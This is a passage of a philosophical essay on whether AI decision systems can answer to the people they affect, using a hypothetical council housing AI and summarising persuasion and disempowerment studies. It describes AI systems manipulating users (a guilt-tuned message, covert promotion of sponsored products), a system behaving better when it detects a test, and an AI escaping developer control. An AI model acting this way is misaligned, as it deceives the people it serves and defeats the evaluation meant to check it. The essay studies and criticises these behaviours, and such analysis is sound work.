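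Ana may not be able to tell which of these is true. Morrison and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about a company that justifies everything it does by its profits. The company may be unable to recognise anyone else's authority, or it may be able to but not bother, in which case it is acting immorally. Either way, Ana has a complaint against somebody if a person or institution put her under the system. Her position would be worse if an AI had escaped its developers' control and taken over the housing office. If that AI lacked the competence, and nobody had been careless in building it, she would have suffered a misfortune, as she would in a storm.

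If the objection is right and no AI has the competence, version 3, the system that answers Ana's complaints, can't answer her on its own behalf. The council might still answer her through it, as it might by letter, but only if officials took responsibility for the system's replies and accepted being bound by them.

### Why an AI might lack the competence

Today's AI systems can explain why a complaint is fair and apologise for their mistakes, but this is weak evidence that they recognise anyone's authority, because they learned from text in which people complain and apologise. Version 2 might say sorry to Ana only because apologies calm her down.

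Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making language models more capable would not make them accountable, because accountability doesn't depend on ability. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of each other's commitments. On this view, you can make a commitment only if you have a position in the practice, which means that others can challenge what you say and penalise you for it, and that you bear the consequences if they stop accepting your word. A model's output enters the practice, but only people judge whether it is correct and answer for relying on it.

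Fenoglio applies this to experiments in which a researcher inserted a concept's representation into a model's internal activity and found that the model could sometimes report the concept. He thinks even a model that reliably described its own workings would not have committed itself to anything.

Position can't be all that matters, though. Suppose a country treats married women as minors, so that nobody may hold them to a contract. They have lost a position in the practice of making commitments, but they can still make and keep commitments, which is part of why the law wrongs them. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI the position it lacks. If they could, people would need a way to decide which systems were fit for it, which is again a question of competence.

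Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, considers what people lose when a machine makes decisions about them. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, so it makes little difference whether a doctor or a program does it. But he thinks a criminal sentence from a robot judge would sacrifice something important, even if it was less biased than a human judge's. It would lack the reciprocity among fellow citizens that he regards as central to the rule of law, and the defendant might be unable to understand the machine's reasoning as a set of reasons for sending him to prison. Tasioulas adds that machines have no share in human solidarity, and that nobody can hold them accountable the way they can a human judge.

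A human judge is subject to the law she applies and could be tried under it herself. A machine that nobody could imprison would not share that position with the defendant. So part of what Tasioulas values would be missing even if the machine had second-personal competence and recognised the defendant's demands perfectly. Ana might similarly want a person to decide where she lives because a person also needs somewhere to live. Her complaint would then be against whoever replaced that person with a machine.

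Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. AFPBB News (2026) reported that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that people have "the responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications".

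A legal person, such as a company, is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Suppose the council made its housing AI a legal person with its own £10,000. Residents would have to sue the AI, and when the money ran out, the council could say that the AI had made the decisions. If the AI lacked second-personal competence, nobody who could answer the residents would be required to do so. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the council liable as well, so the Pope's warning applies most strongly to laws that let an AI's liability replace the liability of the people behind it.

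### Corporations as a comparison

People already demand answers from things that have no feelings of their own. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. Morrison and colleagues begin with this case because people were angry with the airline itself, and its response to them made them angrier.

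Morrison and colleagues use Darwall's theory to work out what a corporation would need to be a moral agent. First, outsiders must be able to form attitudes such as resentment toward it. Second, they must be able to start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes. Third, it must be able to acknowledge their authority. This involves giving weight to their complaints because those people made them, considering its own conduct from their point of view, and then either justifying that conduct or admitting fault and making amends. Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any corporation meets all three conditions.

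A dialogue requires that complaints reach whoever or whatever makes the decisions. If a company hires someone to read comments on Twitter but never passes those comments to the people who make decisions, the customers are only talking to one another. Ana could have the same problem with a friendly chatbot that had no connection to the program that allocates flats.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee the third condition, as Morrison and colleagues show with an imaginary charity called ImpactCo. The charity runs schools that improve children's chances in life, and it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. It understands that this is a terrible crime, but it weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason and revise its plans, but in its culture the children's complaints matter only for their effect on its mission.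 Version 2 treats Ana's complaints in much the same way, although its mission is her welfare.

If ImpactCo's culture is so bad that it can't acknowledge the children's authority, then on this theory it isn't a moral agent, and the cover-up isn't strictly its own wrong. Morrison and colleagues answer the worry that this excuses ImpactCo by saying that courts may still punish such an organisation, because punishment can change its behaviour, much as people train a dog without expecting it to give reasons. A corporation's officers also can't escape responsibility by pointing to the corporation. Likewise, the makers of Ana's system could not excuse themselves by saying that they had built something incapable of answering her.

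Some philosophers think that blame makes sense only if its target has feelings. David Shoemaker argues that angry blame demands remorse, which he understands as the pain of seeing what you did from the victim's perspective. A corporation can't feel this, so he thinks the victim can never be sure that its apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't directly check whether other people are sincere either, so we rely on credible signals. A company can give one by compensating the victim and changing how it works. An AI would probably need to back its apologies this way even more than a company does, because it can produce a thousand of them with almost no effort.

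The comparison with corporations gives less support to the idea that an AI can see itself as others see it. Morrison and colleagues' best argument that a corporation can do this is that its members can, and that its procedures may combine their judgments. A board member can imagine how a dismissed worker sees the company, but an AI has no board members to do this for it. If corporations can be moral agents, that suggests feelings are not essential to accountability, but it doesn't show that an AI has anything that could replace a company's members.

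### Persons without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI could itself have the necessary abilities even if it felt nothing. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens are free and equal because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself. Rawls called citizens with these powers "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", so they don't need to show how strongly they feel for their claims on society to count.

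The sense of justice seems to require more than good behaviour, because Rawls wanted citizens to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read this as requiring a commitment that is reliable across different circumstances, rather than a feeling of commitment. They argue that Rawls drew the distinction because he was worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and will break them once they have enough power, when committed citizens would still keep to them.

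Researchers could simulate a series of votes, put an AI in the majority in some and the minority in others, and test whether it followed the same principles throughout. A capable system might notice the test and behave better than usual, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge. But nobody can run such an experiment on human citizens, and Kant doubted that people can be certain even of their own motives.

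An objection to saying that an AI has the second power is that nothing can be good or bad for something that has no feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Her idea of a good life doesn't involve her feelings, and they see no reason why an AI could not have a similar idea, perhaps about scientific discovery. They add that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that can choose and revise its own aims that those aims can't be good for it. This second reply is less persuasive, because people who doubt that anything matters to an AI will also doubt that it can be treated paternalistically.

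Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's AI systems have either power. Although language models encode a great deal of ethical knowledge, they act on it too inconsistently. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that the powers will emerge by themselves, and think designers would probably have to build systems with memory and stable commitments specifically to produce them.

Being reliable also doesn't make someone accountable. Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's feet could pass the simulated-votes test and still deny that he answers to anyone. An AI with second-personal competence would have to accept that it answers to Ana, and so owes her an apology if it fails her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that a sense of justice, as they understand it, includes being able to justify oneself to others. Anyone who agrees with Shoemaker that a real apology requires remorse will say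 that the AI needs feelings after all.

### Giving an AI obligations by convention

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer, often to solve practical problems. They think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes something a person. A community can also confer some of these rights and responsibilities without the others. For example, it could make an AI liable to penalties without letting it vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage".

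Their main precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Courts therefore allow people to sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Officials can arrest it, and if the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victims.

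Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Then it harms someone. No owner is left to sue, and the code may have come from volunteers all over the world. If the law made the AI a person for this purpose, a court could seize its money or stop its software from running. The AI would need to be "addressable", meaning that people could identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A registration system could make this possible, much as it does for companies.

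This would help Ana if an ownerless AI damaged her flat. It would do less for her complaint about being moved, because the council is easy to find. It also offers her compensation more than a hearing, just as a court can make a ship pay without the ship owing the victims an explanation. If usefulness can't establish authority, as Darwall argues, it can't establish that an AI is accountable either.

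Leibo and colleagues would ask what practical difference this makes. One difference is that an AI that people only penalised would learn to avoid penalties, which it might do either by treating Ana better or by discouraging her from complaining. An AI that recognised her authority would have a reason not to discourage her. But Leibo and colleagues could fairly respond that penalties are at least a tool people can use while philosophers still disagree about competence.

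A more serious difficulty is that their view also applies to people. They hold that personhood, whether moral or legal, is always a status that a community confers. If that is right, Ana has standing only as long as the community recognises it. An AI system that gradually persuaded a city to stop recognising its residents as persons would not then be denying them a standing they already had. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject views of this kind. They think we have no choice about whether to respect persons, so a community that ignored an artificial person would wrong it, whatever the community's conventions.

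### Whether an AI could make demands in return

If an AI can owe Ana an answer, she may owe it something too. When Ana holds the AI responsible for moving her, she assumes that it can hold itself to her demands, just as the sergeant in Darwall's example assumes the private can hold himself to the sergeant's. Darwall bases standing on this ability, so an AI that had it could presumably demand that Ana not lie to it about her symptoms or break an agreement with it. Critics such as Watson, who doubt that accountability must be equal, could say that the AI owes Ana more than she owes it, but it would be harder to explain how she could owe it nothing.

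*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* runs this reasoning in the opposite direction to argue that present-day models don't respect the people they talk to. Speakers in a cooperative conversation have what the paper calls discursive respect, which means they give proper weight to what the other person is trying to achieve and speak accordingly. A speaker who receives this respect without returning it takes advantage of the other, so there is a duty to return it. Someone who walks away while you are mid-sentence owes you an explanation or an apology, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is replying. The paper concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have to return it.

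This inference may be too quick. A helpline volunteer can tell callers that they are free to hang up. A caller who does so owes her no apology, even though she may have fully respected him. Perhaps a chatbot's role is likewise what makes it acceptable to leave it mid-sentence. The paper also argues that disrespect can make people, but not current models, feel small and can damage how they see themselves. This difference doesn't depend on roles. The paper accepts that if an AI became vulnerable in this way, the same reasoning would support the view that it is capable of cooperative speech. We would then owe it respect in conversation.

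Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that an AI with both moral powers would have claims on people, whether or not disrespect could hurt it. They think such systems differ too much from humans for existing human rights simply to be extended to them. An artificial person might copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, so "one person, one vote" would no longer have a clear meaning. Rawls also assumed that no citizen was powerful enough to dominate the rest, but an AI might be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour recognising artificial persons while rethinking what they and human beings would owe one another. They leave open whether the two should share a constitution.

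Lazar had earlier briefly defended the opposite response, which replaces Rawls's political idea of a person with one that excludes machines without feelings. Leibo and colleagues offer a different compromise: a community can separate responsibilities from rights, so it need not give an AI both. But they don't rule out rights. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel similar duties to an AI that had taught its children for generations.

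Many people resist the idea that AI could have any claim on us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo XIV wrote that AI has no moral conscience and doesn't bear responsibility for consequences. If he is right, an AI has no claim on us, but it also can't owe us an answer.

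The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a wide range of political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026, opposes legal personhood for AI and adds that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The second demand gives more weight to the possibility that an AI could come to have claims. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, such claims would exist even if legislators refused to recognise them, but developers can avoid building an AI that has them. If developers did this by leaving out second-personal competence, Ana's system could never owe her an answer itself. The city would need people who understood the system's decisions well enough to answer for them and had the power to change them.

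## Whether predicting and steering people rules out addressing them

Version 2 of Ana's system studies how she responds and acts on what it finds, while Version 3 treats her complaint as a claim. Strawson called the objective and participant attitudes profoundly opposed. If they exclude each other completely, an AI that modelled Ana in enough detail could no longer address her, even if it could answer for its decisions.

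### Studying people and dealing with them

Strawson himself described people who combine the two attitudes. Parents of young children can't take either in its pure form, because a child only gradually becomes able to hold moral attitudes and be held to them. A father who gets his three-year-old to say sorry is mostly training her, though by the time she is ten he is mostly talking to her. A psychoanalyst sets aside his ordinary reactions to a patient's outbursts to help the patient reach a point where this is no longer necessary.

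A parent's or an analyst's management of someone is meant to end. A system could likewise take charge of Ana during an asthma attack and answer to her once she could breathe. Neither comparison would justify a system meant to manage her for the rest of her life.

In *Accountability (II)*, Bennett (2008) tried to explain why the attitudes conflict. He takes the objective attitude to be an inquiry into how something is built or how it works. When people think hard about what caused someone to hurt them, their resentment tends to fade, whether they decide that earlier events made the act inevitable or that it was partly a matter of chance. If their findings were responsible, opposite findings should not have the same effect. Bennett concludes that the inquiry itself drives out the resentment, without showing that the resentment was inappropriate.

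Engineers who trace exactly why Ana complained may therefore stop feeling that anyone owes her a reply. On Bennett's account, thinking about her in this way makes her claim hard to notice, but nothing they have discovered cancels it.

Bennett is more tentative about why inquiry has this effect. He suggests that resentment and gratitude prepare us to deal with someone, while the objective attitude prepares us to investigate, and that people can't easily prepare for both. He compares this to preparing for a sexual encounter and an after-dinner speech at the same time. He also reports that some people say their resentment survives the closest scrutiny, so the conflict may vary from person to person. If the conflict comes from the limits of human attention, an AI might not share it. It could predict Ana's behaviour in one process and consider her claims in another.

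Bennett also separates acknowledging a claim from feeling resentment or guilt. He imagines accepting that you have a claim to his goodwill, regretting that he failed you, and correcting his behaviour, all without remorse. So even if studying people closely did drive out these feelings, it would not have to drive out the acknowledgement of claims, which Darwall cares about.

Everyday cases support this. A good maths teacher knows which line of a proof you will get wrong and has an example ready. An old friend knows you will say no to karaoke and asks anyway. Nobody thinks either of them has stopped treating you as a person. Version 3 would also need to predict Ana to some extent, since it couldn't explain a decision to her without some idea of what she would understand. If there is a fault, it must lie in what a system does with its predictions.

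### A complaint the AI saw coming

Suppose that on Monday the AI is certain Ana will complain on Wednesday about her move, and certain of every word she will use. On Wednesday she complains.

As data, her complaint is now worthless. Imagine first a less capable system that thinks it 50 per cent likely that Ana misses her sister. It expects a complaint with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. When she complains, it should raise its estimate that she misses her sister to 80 per cent. In general, if H is a hypothesis about Ana and C is her complaint, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of H:

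P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

If a system was certain of the complaint, P(C) is 1. P(C | H) must then also be 1 for every hypothesis the system gives any chance of being true, so P(H | C) equals P(H). Its probabilities for those hypotheses are therefore the same on Wednesday evening as they were on Monday. Version 2 may have booked the choir on Tuesday, and it would miss no information if it switched off its microphone before she spoke.

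Version 3 might have predicted the complaint just as well and prepared a reply. But only Ana could press the complaint or let it drop, and until Wednesday she had done neither. Once she presses it, the system owes her its reply.

The difference is clearer when Ana's words directly change what the system may do. Suppose the system has promised to hold her old flat until Friday in case she wants to move back, and it predicts with certainty that she will turn the flat down that day. On Wednesday a family asks for the flat. The system can't let it to them yet, because Ana still has the option. Her refusal on Friday will add no information, but it will allow the system to let the flat to someone else.

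The system could also phone her on Wednesday and ask her to release it from the promise. Even if it is certain that she will say "Of course, let them have it," it still has to make the call. The same is true of a waiver. If Ana has a right to a day's notice before repair workers come in, the system needs her agreement to send them in this afternoon, even if it is confident that she would give it.

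### Why predicted consent is not consent

Someone who cares only about results will wonder what the phone call achieves, since the family gets the flat and Ana is equally happy either way.

The call matters because a person consents by exercising an authority she has. A chess player who is sure of her opponent's next move still can't make it for him, and a bank that is sure a customer will sign for a loan on Friday can't charge her interest from Wednesday. If being disposed to agree were enough, Ana would already have agreed to thousands of things she had never thought about, and she couldn't leave a question open once others could predict her answer.

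If the family is sleeping in a car and Ana's phone is off, the system might be right to break its promise. But it would owe her an explanation afterwards, which it would not if predicting that she would release it from the promise were enough to release it. Similarly, the officials in the referendum case correctly predicted the missing woman's vote, but they still had not let her vote.

If a system needs Ana's permission to move her, a prediction that she would refuse is enough reason to leave her where she is, but a prediction that she would agree is not enough to move her. The system lacks permission whether she refuses or says nothing, and gets it only if she actually agrees.

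These points apply only where someone needs Ana's permission or where her decision is supposed to settle the matter. Nobody needs her consent to put milk in her tea the way she likes it, and a friend who guesses right is being thoughtful. She can also give general permission in advance, such as by telling the system to run her heating without asking. Its predictions then help it do what she has authorised. Doctors may have to go by what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but they do so as a substitute for consent, because the patient can't give it.

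Requiring real consent does not solve the whole problem, because a system that can predict Ana's answers can also choose which one she gives. Suppose there are forty ways of asking her to move, and she would say yes to three. If the system picks one of those three and asks politely, her yes is genuine, but it was certain before the system asked.

Khurana (2021), in *The struggle for recognition and the authority of the second person*, warns that formally granting people the authority to make and answer demands can hide the fact that a relation is still one-sided. A system that always asked for Ana's agreement, and always got it, might be an example.

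### Reasons, warnings, defaults and weak spots

Whether it is an example depends on how the system gets Ana to agree. One test is whether the influence would still work if she knew how it worked and why the system had used it. The table applies this test to four ways of getting her to accept the flat across the river, assuming that the system can report its real reasons.

| What the system does | What Ana would learn | Would it still work? |
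|---|---|---|
| **Reason:** it shows her the damp readings from her old flat. | It thinks the damp is a good reason to move. | Yes, unless she finds something wrong with the reason. |
| **Warning:** it tells her that the building will close for repairs in June. | It wants her to have time to plan. | Yes, if the building really will close. |
| **Default:** it sends a form with "move" already ticked. | Many people leave a form as they find it. | Perhaps. She may be glad to save the effort, or she may untick the box. |
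| **Tuned message:** on a lonely Sunday evening, it writes that her late mother would want her to take care of herself. | It chose the hour and the mention of her mother because guilt makes her give in. | Probably not, and she would be angry. |

The reason passes less easily than it first appears to. The system might have chosen the damp readings from forty facts because they were the most likely to persuade Ana, and left out that the new building has damp too. If she learned this, she would want to see the other thirty-nine facts.

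Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and argue that online systems can use it to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The message about Ana's mother fits this definition well. But people can also manipulate each other openly. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, give a chatbot's "Why are you ignoring me?" as an example of an emotionally manipulative tactic. A user can see what that question is for and still feel guilty.

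Robert Noggle's account handles this case better. He thinks a manipulator tries to give you beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of the manipulator's own standards, such as guilt about something the manipulator knows isn't your fault. It is less clear what this implies about a kind system that uses flattery to get Ana to believe something true about her lungs.

Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can leave your reasoning intact and even offer you good reasons. He is still a manipulator because good reasons don't guide his choice of method, and he would have used bad ones if they had worked better. This fits version 2, which does whatever will make Ana content. If she refutes its argument about the damp, it tries the message about her mother. Nothing she says can persuade it to stop trying to influence her, because it uses each objection to choose what to try next.

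Defaults are harder to classify. They are one kind of nudge, a small change in how choices are presented that predictably alters what people do without forbidding anything or greatly changing the incentives. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend such changes. They argue that choices have to be presented in some way, and that a government should not use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a watchful person should also be able to spot the nudge when it happens.

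Ana's ticked box could meet both conditions if it were easy to see and untick. But the system could have left both boxes empty and asked her to choose, so no one can defend the tick as unavoidable. A default seems harmless for deciding whether she gets letters on paper, but it is harder to defend for deciding where she lives.

The disclosure test also has some counterintuitive results. Threats pass it, since a gunman's victim knows exactly how the gun is supposed to influence him. A kind remark can fail it, because a friend who tells you before an interview that you look calm may help you less if you know she says this to everyone who looks terrified. An influence can also fail because people sometimes resist it to prove a prediction wrong. So failing the test does not always show that an influence is disrespectful, but it gives Ana a reason to ask what the system was doing.

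### Experiments on persuasion

Many people fear that AI will learn each person's weaknesses and exploit them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), through three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

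In some conversations the models received personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some cases their age, gender and party. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalising added a full point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two subtler techniques, one of which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

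Giving people facts looks much more like addressing them than working on their weaknesses does, but the facts the models gave were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The models also had far less information about each participant than a city's AI would have about Ana after several years, so the small effect of personalising in these experiments doesn't show how well a system could use her medical records, her messages and its own record of what has worked on her before.

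Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win a £1,000 prize. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

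The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner said something false.

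When someone gives Ana a reason, she can examine it, but thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about fourteen minutes leave her little time to examine any of them. The 2026 data don't settle why the number of claims matters so much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the person finds convincing, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, people could be weighing reasons, though hurriedly. The third would probably fail the disclosure test, because people would be less impressed by a long list if they knew the other side had made it long to impress them.

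The researchers did not test this. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, let alone explain the strategy. Earlier research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, but those labels don't explain how a message is meant to persuade.

The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took a follow-up survey five to ten months later. One conversation might therefore do little lasting harm to Ana's judgment, but nobody yet knows what daily conversations would do.

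### A warning label and a full explanation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to the disclosure test. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot, and afterwards tried to identify any books it had promoted.

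| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

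The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot would have recommended any other fifth of the catalogue just as strongly. This is close to what Gorin means by manipulation. The chatbot was about 20 points less effective when it had to conceal its aim.

The warning and labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. But participants learned from them only that the chatbot was promoting certain books, not how it was doing so.

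After the task, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. In each group that had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, even in the group that had seen the labels. In the search group, the change was not statistically significant.

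So the fuller explanation changed some minds that the label had not, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have liked it, or the chatbot may have persuaded them so well that learning about its influence came too late. A free e-book also matters much less than a home. Still, the result suggests that disrespectful influence can keep working after it is disclosed. Finding out whether a message would still work on Ana after she understood it is therefore not enough, because she might go along with it and still have good grounds to object to how the system had treated her.

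### When people ask an AI to decide

The AI in these experiments tried to persuade people who hadn't asked for its opinion, but in everyday use people often do ask. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the company's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions out of line with their values.

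Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Where the risk concerned value judgments, users almost always asked Claude for a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave one, and they seldom argued. Other users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives and sent them word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

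Users gave conversations with at least a moderate risk a thumbs-up more often than average, but their ratings were below average when there were signs they had acted against their own values. A company that trained its assistant on quick ratings could therefore end up rewarding the kind of verdict that some people later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

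The study is limited as evidence of whether AI systems address people. It mostly measured the potential for harm, looked at single conversations, and could not track what most users did next. Its definition of disempowerment also concerns what happens to a person's beliefs, values and actions. Version 2 could harm none of these and still treat every complaint of Ana's as data. A low rate of disempowerment therefore doesn't show that a system answers to the people who use it.

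Sharma and colleagues also do not regard all deference as a problem, since adults sometimes knowingly hand decisions to someone else. After a bad winter, Ana might ask the system to choose her meals, bedtime and appointments, and to nag her if she resisted, much as Pettit's drinker hands over the key to his cupboard. The nagging need not be disrespectful, because she would have authorised it. But if she says on Thursday that she wants to run her own life again, the system has to stop that day, even if it predicts with certainty that she will ask it to take over again by Saturday.

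## What an AI would have to do to answer to people

Version 3 of Ana's system treats her complaint about the move as a claim that it must either meet or give a reason for refusing. To build such a system, designers would have to know what this requires. They could find out by removing parts of version 3 and checking when it no longer answers to her.

### Five conditions

Suppose version 3 would take any complaint seriously, but the city's app only lets residents rate their flats from one to five stars. Ana's rating gives the system data, but she can't use it to demand anything. She must be able to reach the system, or the people responsible for it, with a demand in her own words, and in time. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, mentions military systems and high-frequency trading, where machines decide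 so fast that "the 'Why?' always comes too late". If the system rents Ana's old flat to someone else four seconds after moving her, complaining won't get it back. Coeckelbergh adds that people may demand reasons on behalf of someone who can't, such as a neighbour with dementia.

Suppose her complaint arrives in time, but the system carries on letting the flat while it writes her a reply. Her demand has to limit what the system may do. Once she objects, it should stop until it has considered her objection, and then go ahead only if it can justify doing so. Darwall draws a related distinction between being rational, which may only require choosing good means to one's ends, and being reasonable, which requires giving due weight to other people's legitimate demands. Version 2 of Ana's system could be rational without being reasonable.

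A system can wait before refusing an objection without having considered it. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern evidence, and a decision-maker can breach them by ignoring available evidence or by using evidence that it is morally wrong to use. The system would do the first if it never opened a letter from Ana's doctor about how much her sister helps during asthma attacks, and the second if it relied on messages Ana had sent to a therapist. Other duties are practical and concern how the decision-maker acts on what it knows. Grant and colleagues think that lenders and parole boards sometimes breach duties of consideration when they rely on methods whose workings they can't see, and that this is a strong reason against using those methods.

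On this view Ana might have a complaint even if the system had chosen the right flat. But answering to her takes more than considering her, since a conscientious official could weigh everything about Ana in private and never tell her there was a decision to make.

The system must also tell Ana its real reasons. Suppose it moved her to meet a target for hospital admissions, but its letter mentions only the damp in her old flat. The damp was real and would have been a good reason to move her. She spends a month showing that it came from a leaking pipe, which she has had mended, but nothing changes because the damp had no part in the decision. If it had been a real reason, fixing it would have led the system to reconsider the move, unless another reason was enough by itself.

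Next, imagine that the system finds that it confused Ana's lung readings with another patient's. It corrects the record and moves her back without a word. She has her flat again, but she has paid for a van twice, and nobody has acknowledged that she had a right to better treatment. Darwall says that people make themselves answerable to someone they have wronged by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. He cites Adam Smith's observation that resentment aims less at hurting an enemy than at getting him to see that his victim didn't deserve such treatment. Ana has no sign that anyone has seen this. The system also takes no account of her authority to claim or waive compensation.

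Finally, someone must be able to hold the system to all this. Darwall and the republicans disagree about whether accountability can exist without enforcement, but without enforcement Ana would have to rely on the system's good behaviour. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from accountability frameworks, in which an institution uses rules to reward or penalise conduct. It argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that praise and blame can't. Ana's indignation may have no effect on a housing system, but a tribunal could order the council to reverse the move and pay for the van.

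### Why an explanation is not enough

Ana could get a letter that gives the system's real reasons clearly and completely, but comes from an address that doesn't accept replies. By then the old flat is gone, and nobody has the power to change the decision. The letter meets only the condition about real reasons, which isn't enough to make the system answerable to her.

Some explanations even give the explainer more power. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she needs more money in the bank. This is useful to her, but she has to take it on authority because she isn't told why the money matters or whether the designers could have offered her an easier route.

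Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to get their child back. It might advise them to keep the house clean, give up alcohol or move home. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk concludes that "empowering subjection is still subjection," since the system would give parents a way to recover their child but also give the state more control over how they live.

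Publishing everything about the system has a different drawback. Most people need experts to interpret a model's inputs and parameters, and Pamuk points out that these experts often work for the companies that designed the tools. The experts are unelected, but they can choose what to simplify and what to leave out.

Coeckelbergh gives two reasons for wanting explanations. The first goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a responsible agent must know what he is doing, including what instrument he is using. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a risk score she can't explain doesn't fully know what she is doing. The second reason is that the prisoner may ask her why. She owes him an answer because her decision affects him, even if she is satisfied with the score herself. Coeckelbergh concludes that a technical explanation of an AI is only a means of helping the people who build and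 use it answer to those it affects.

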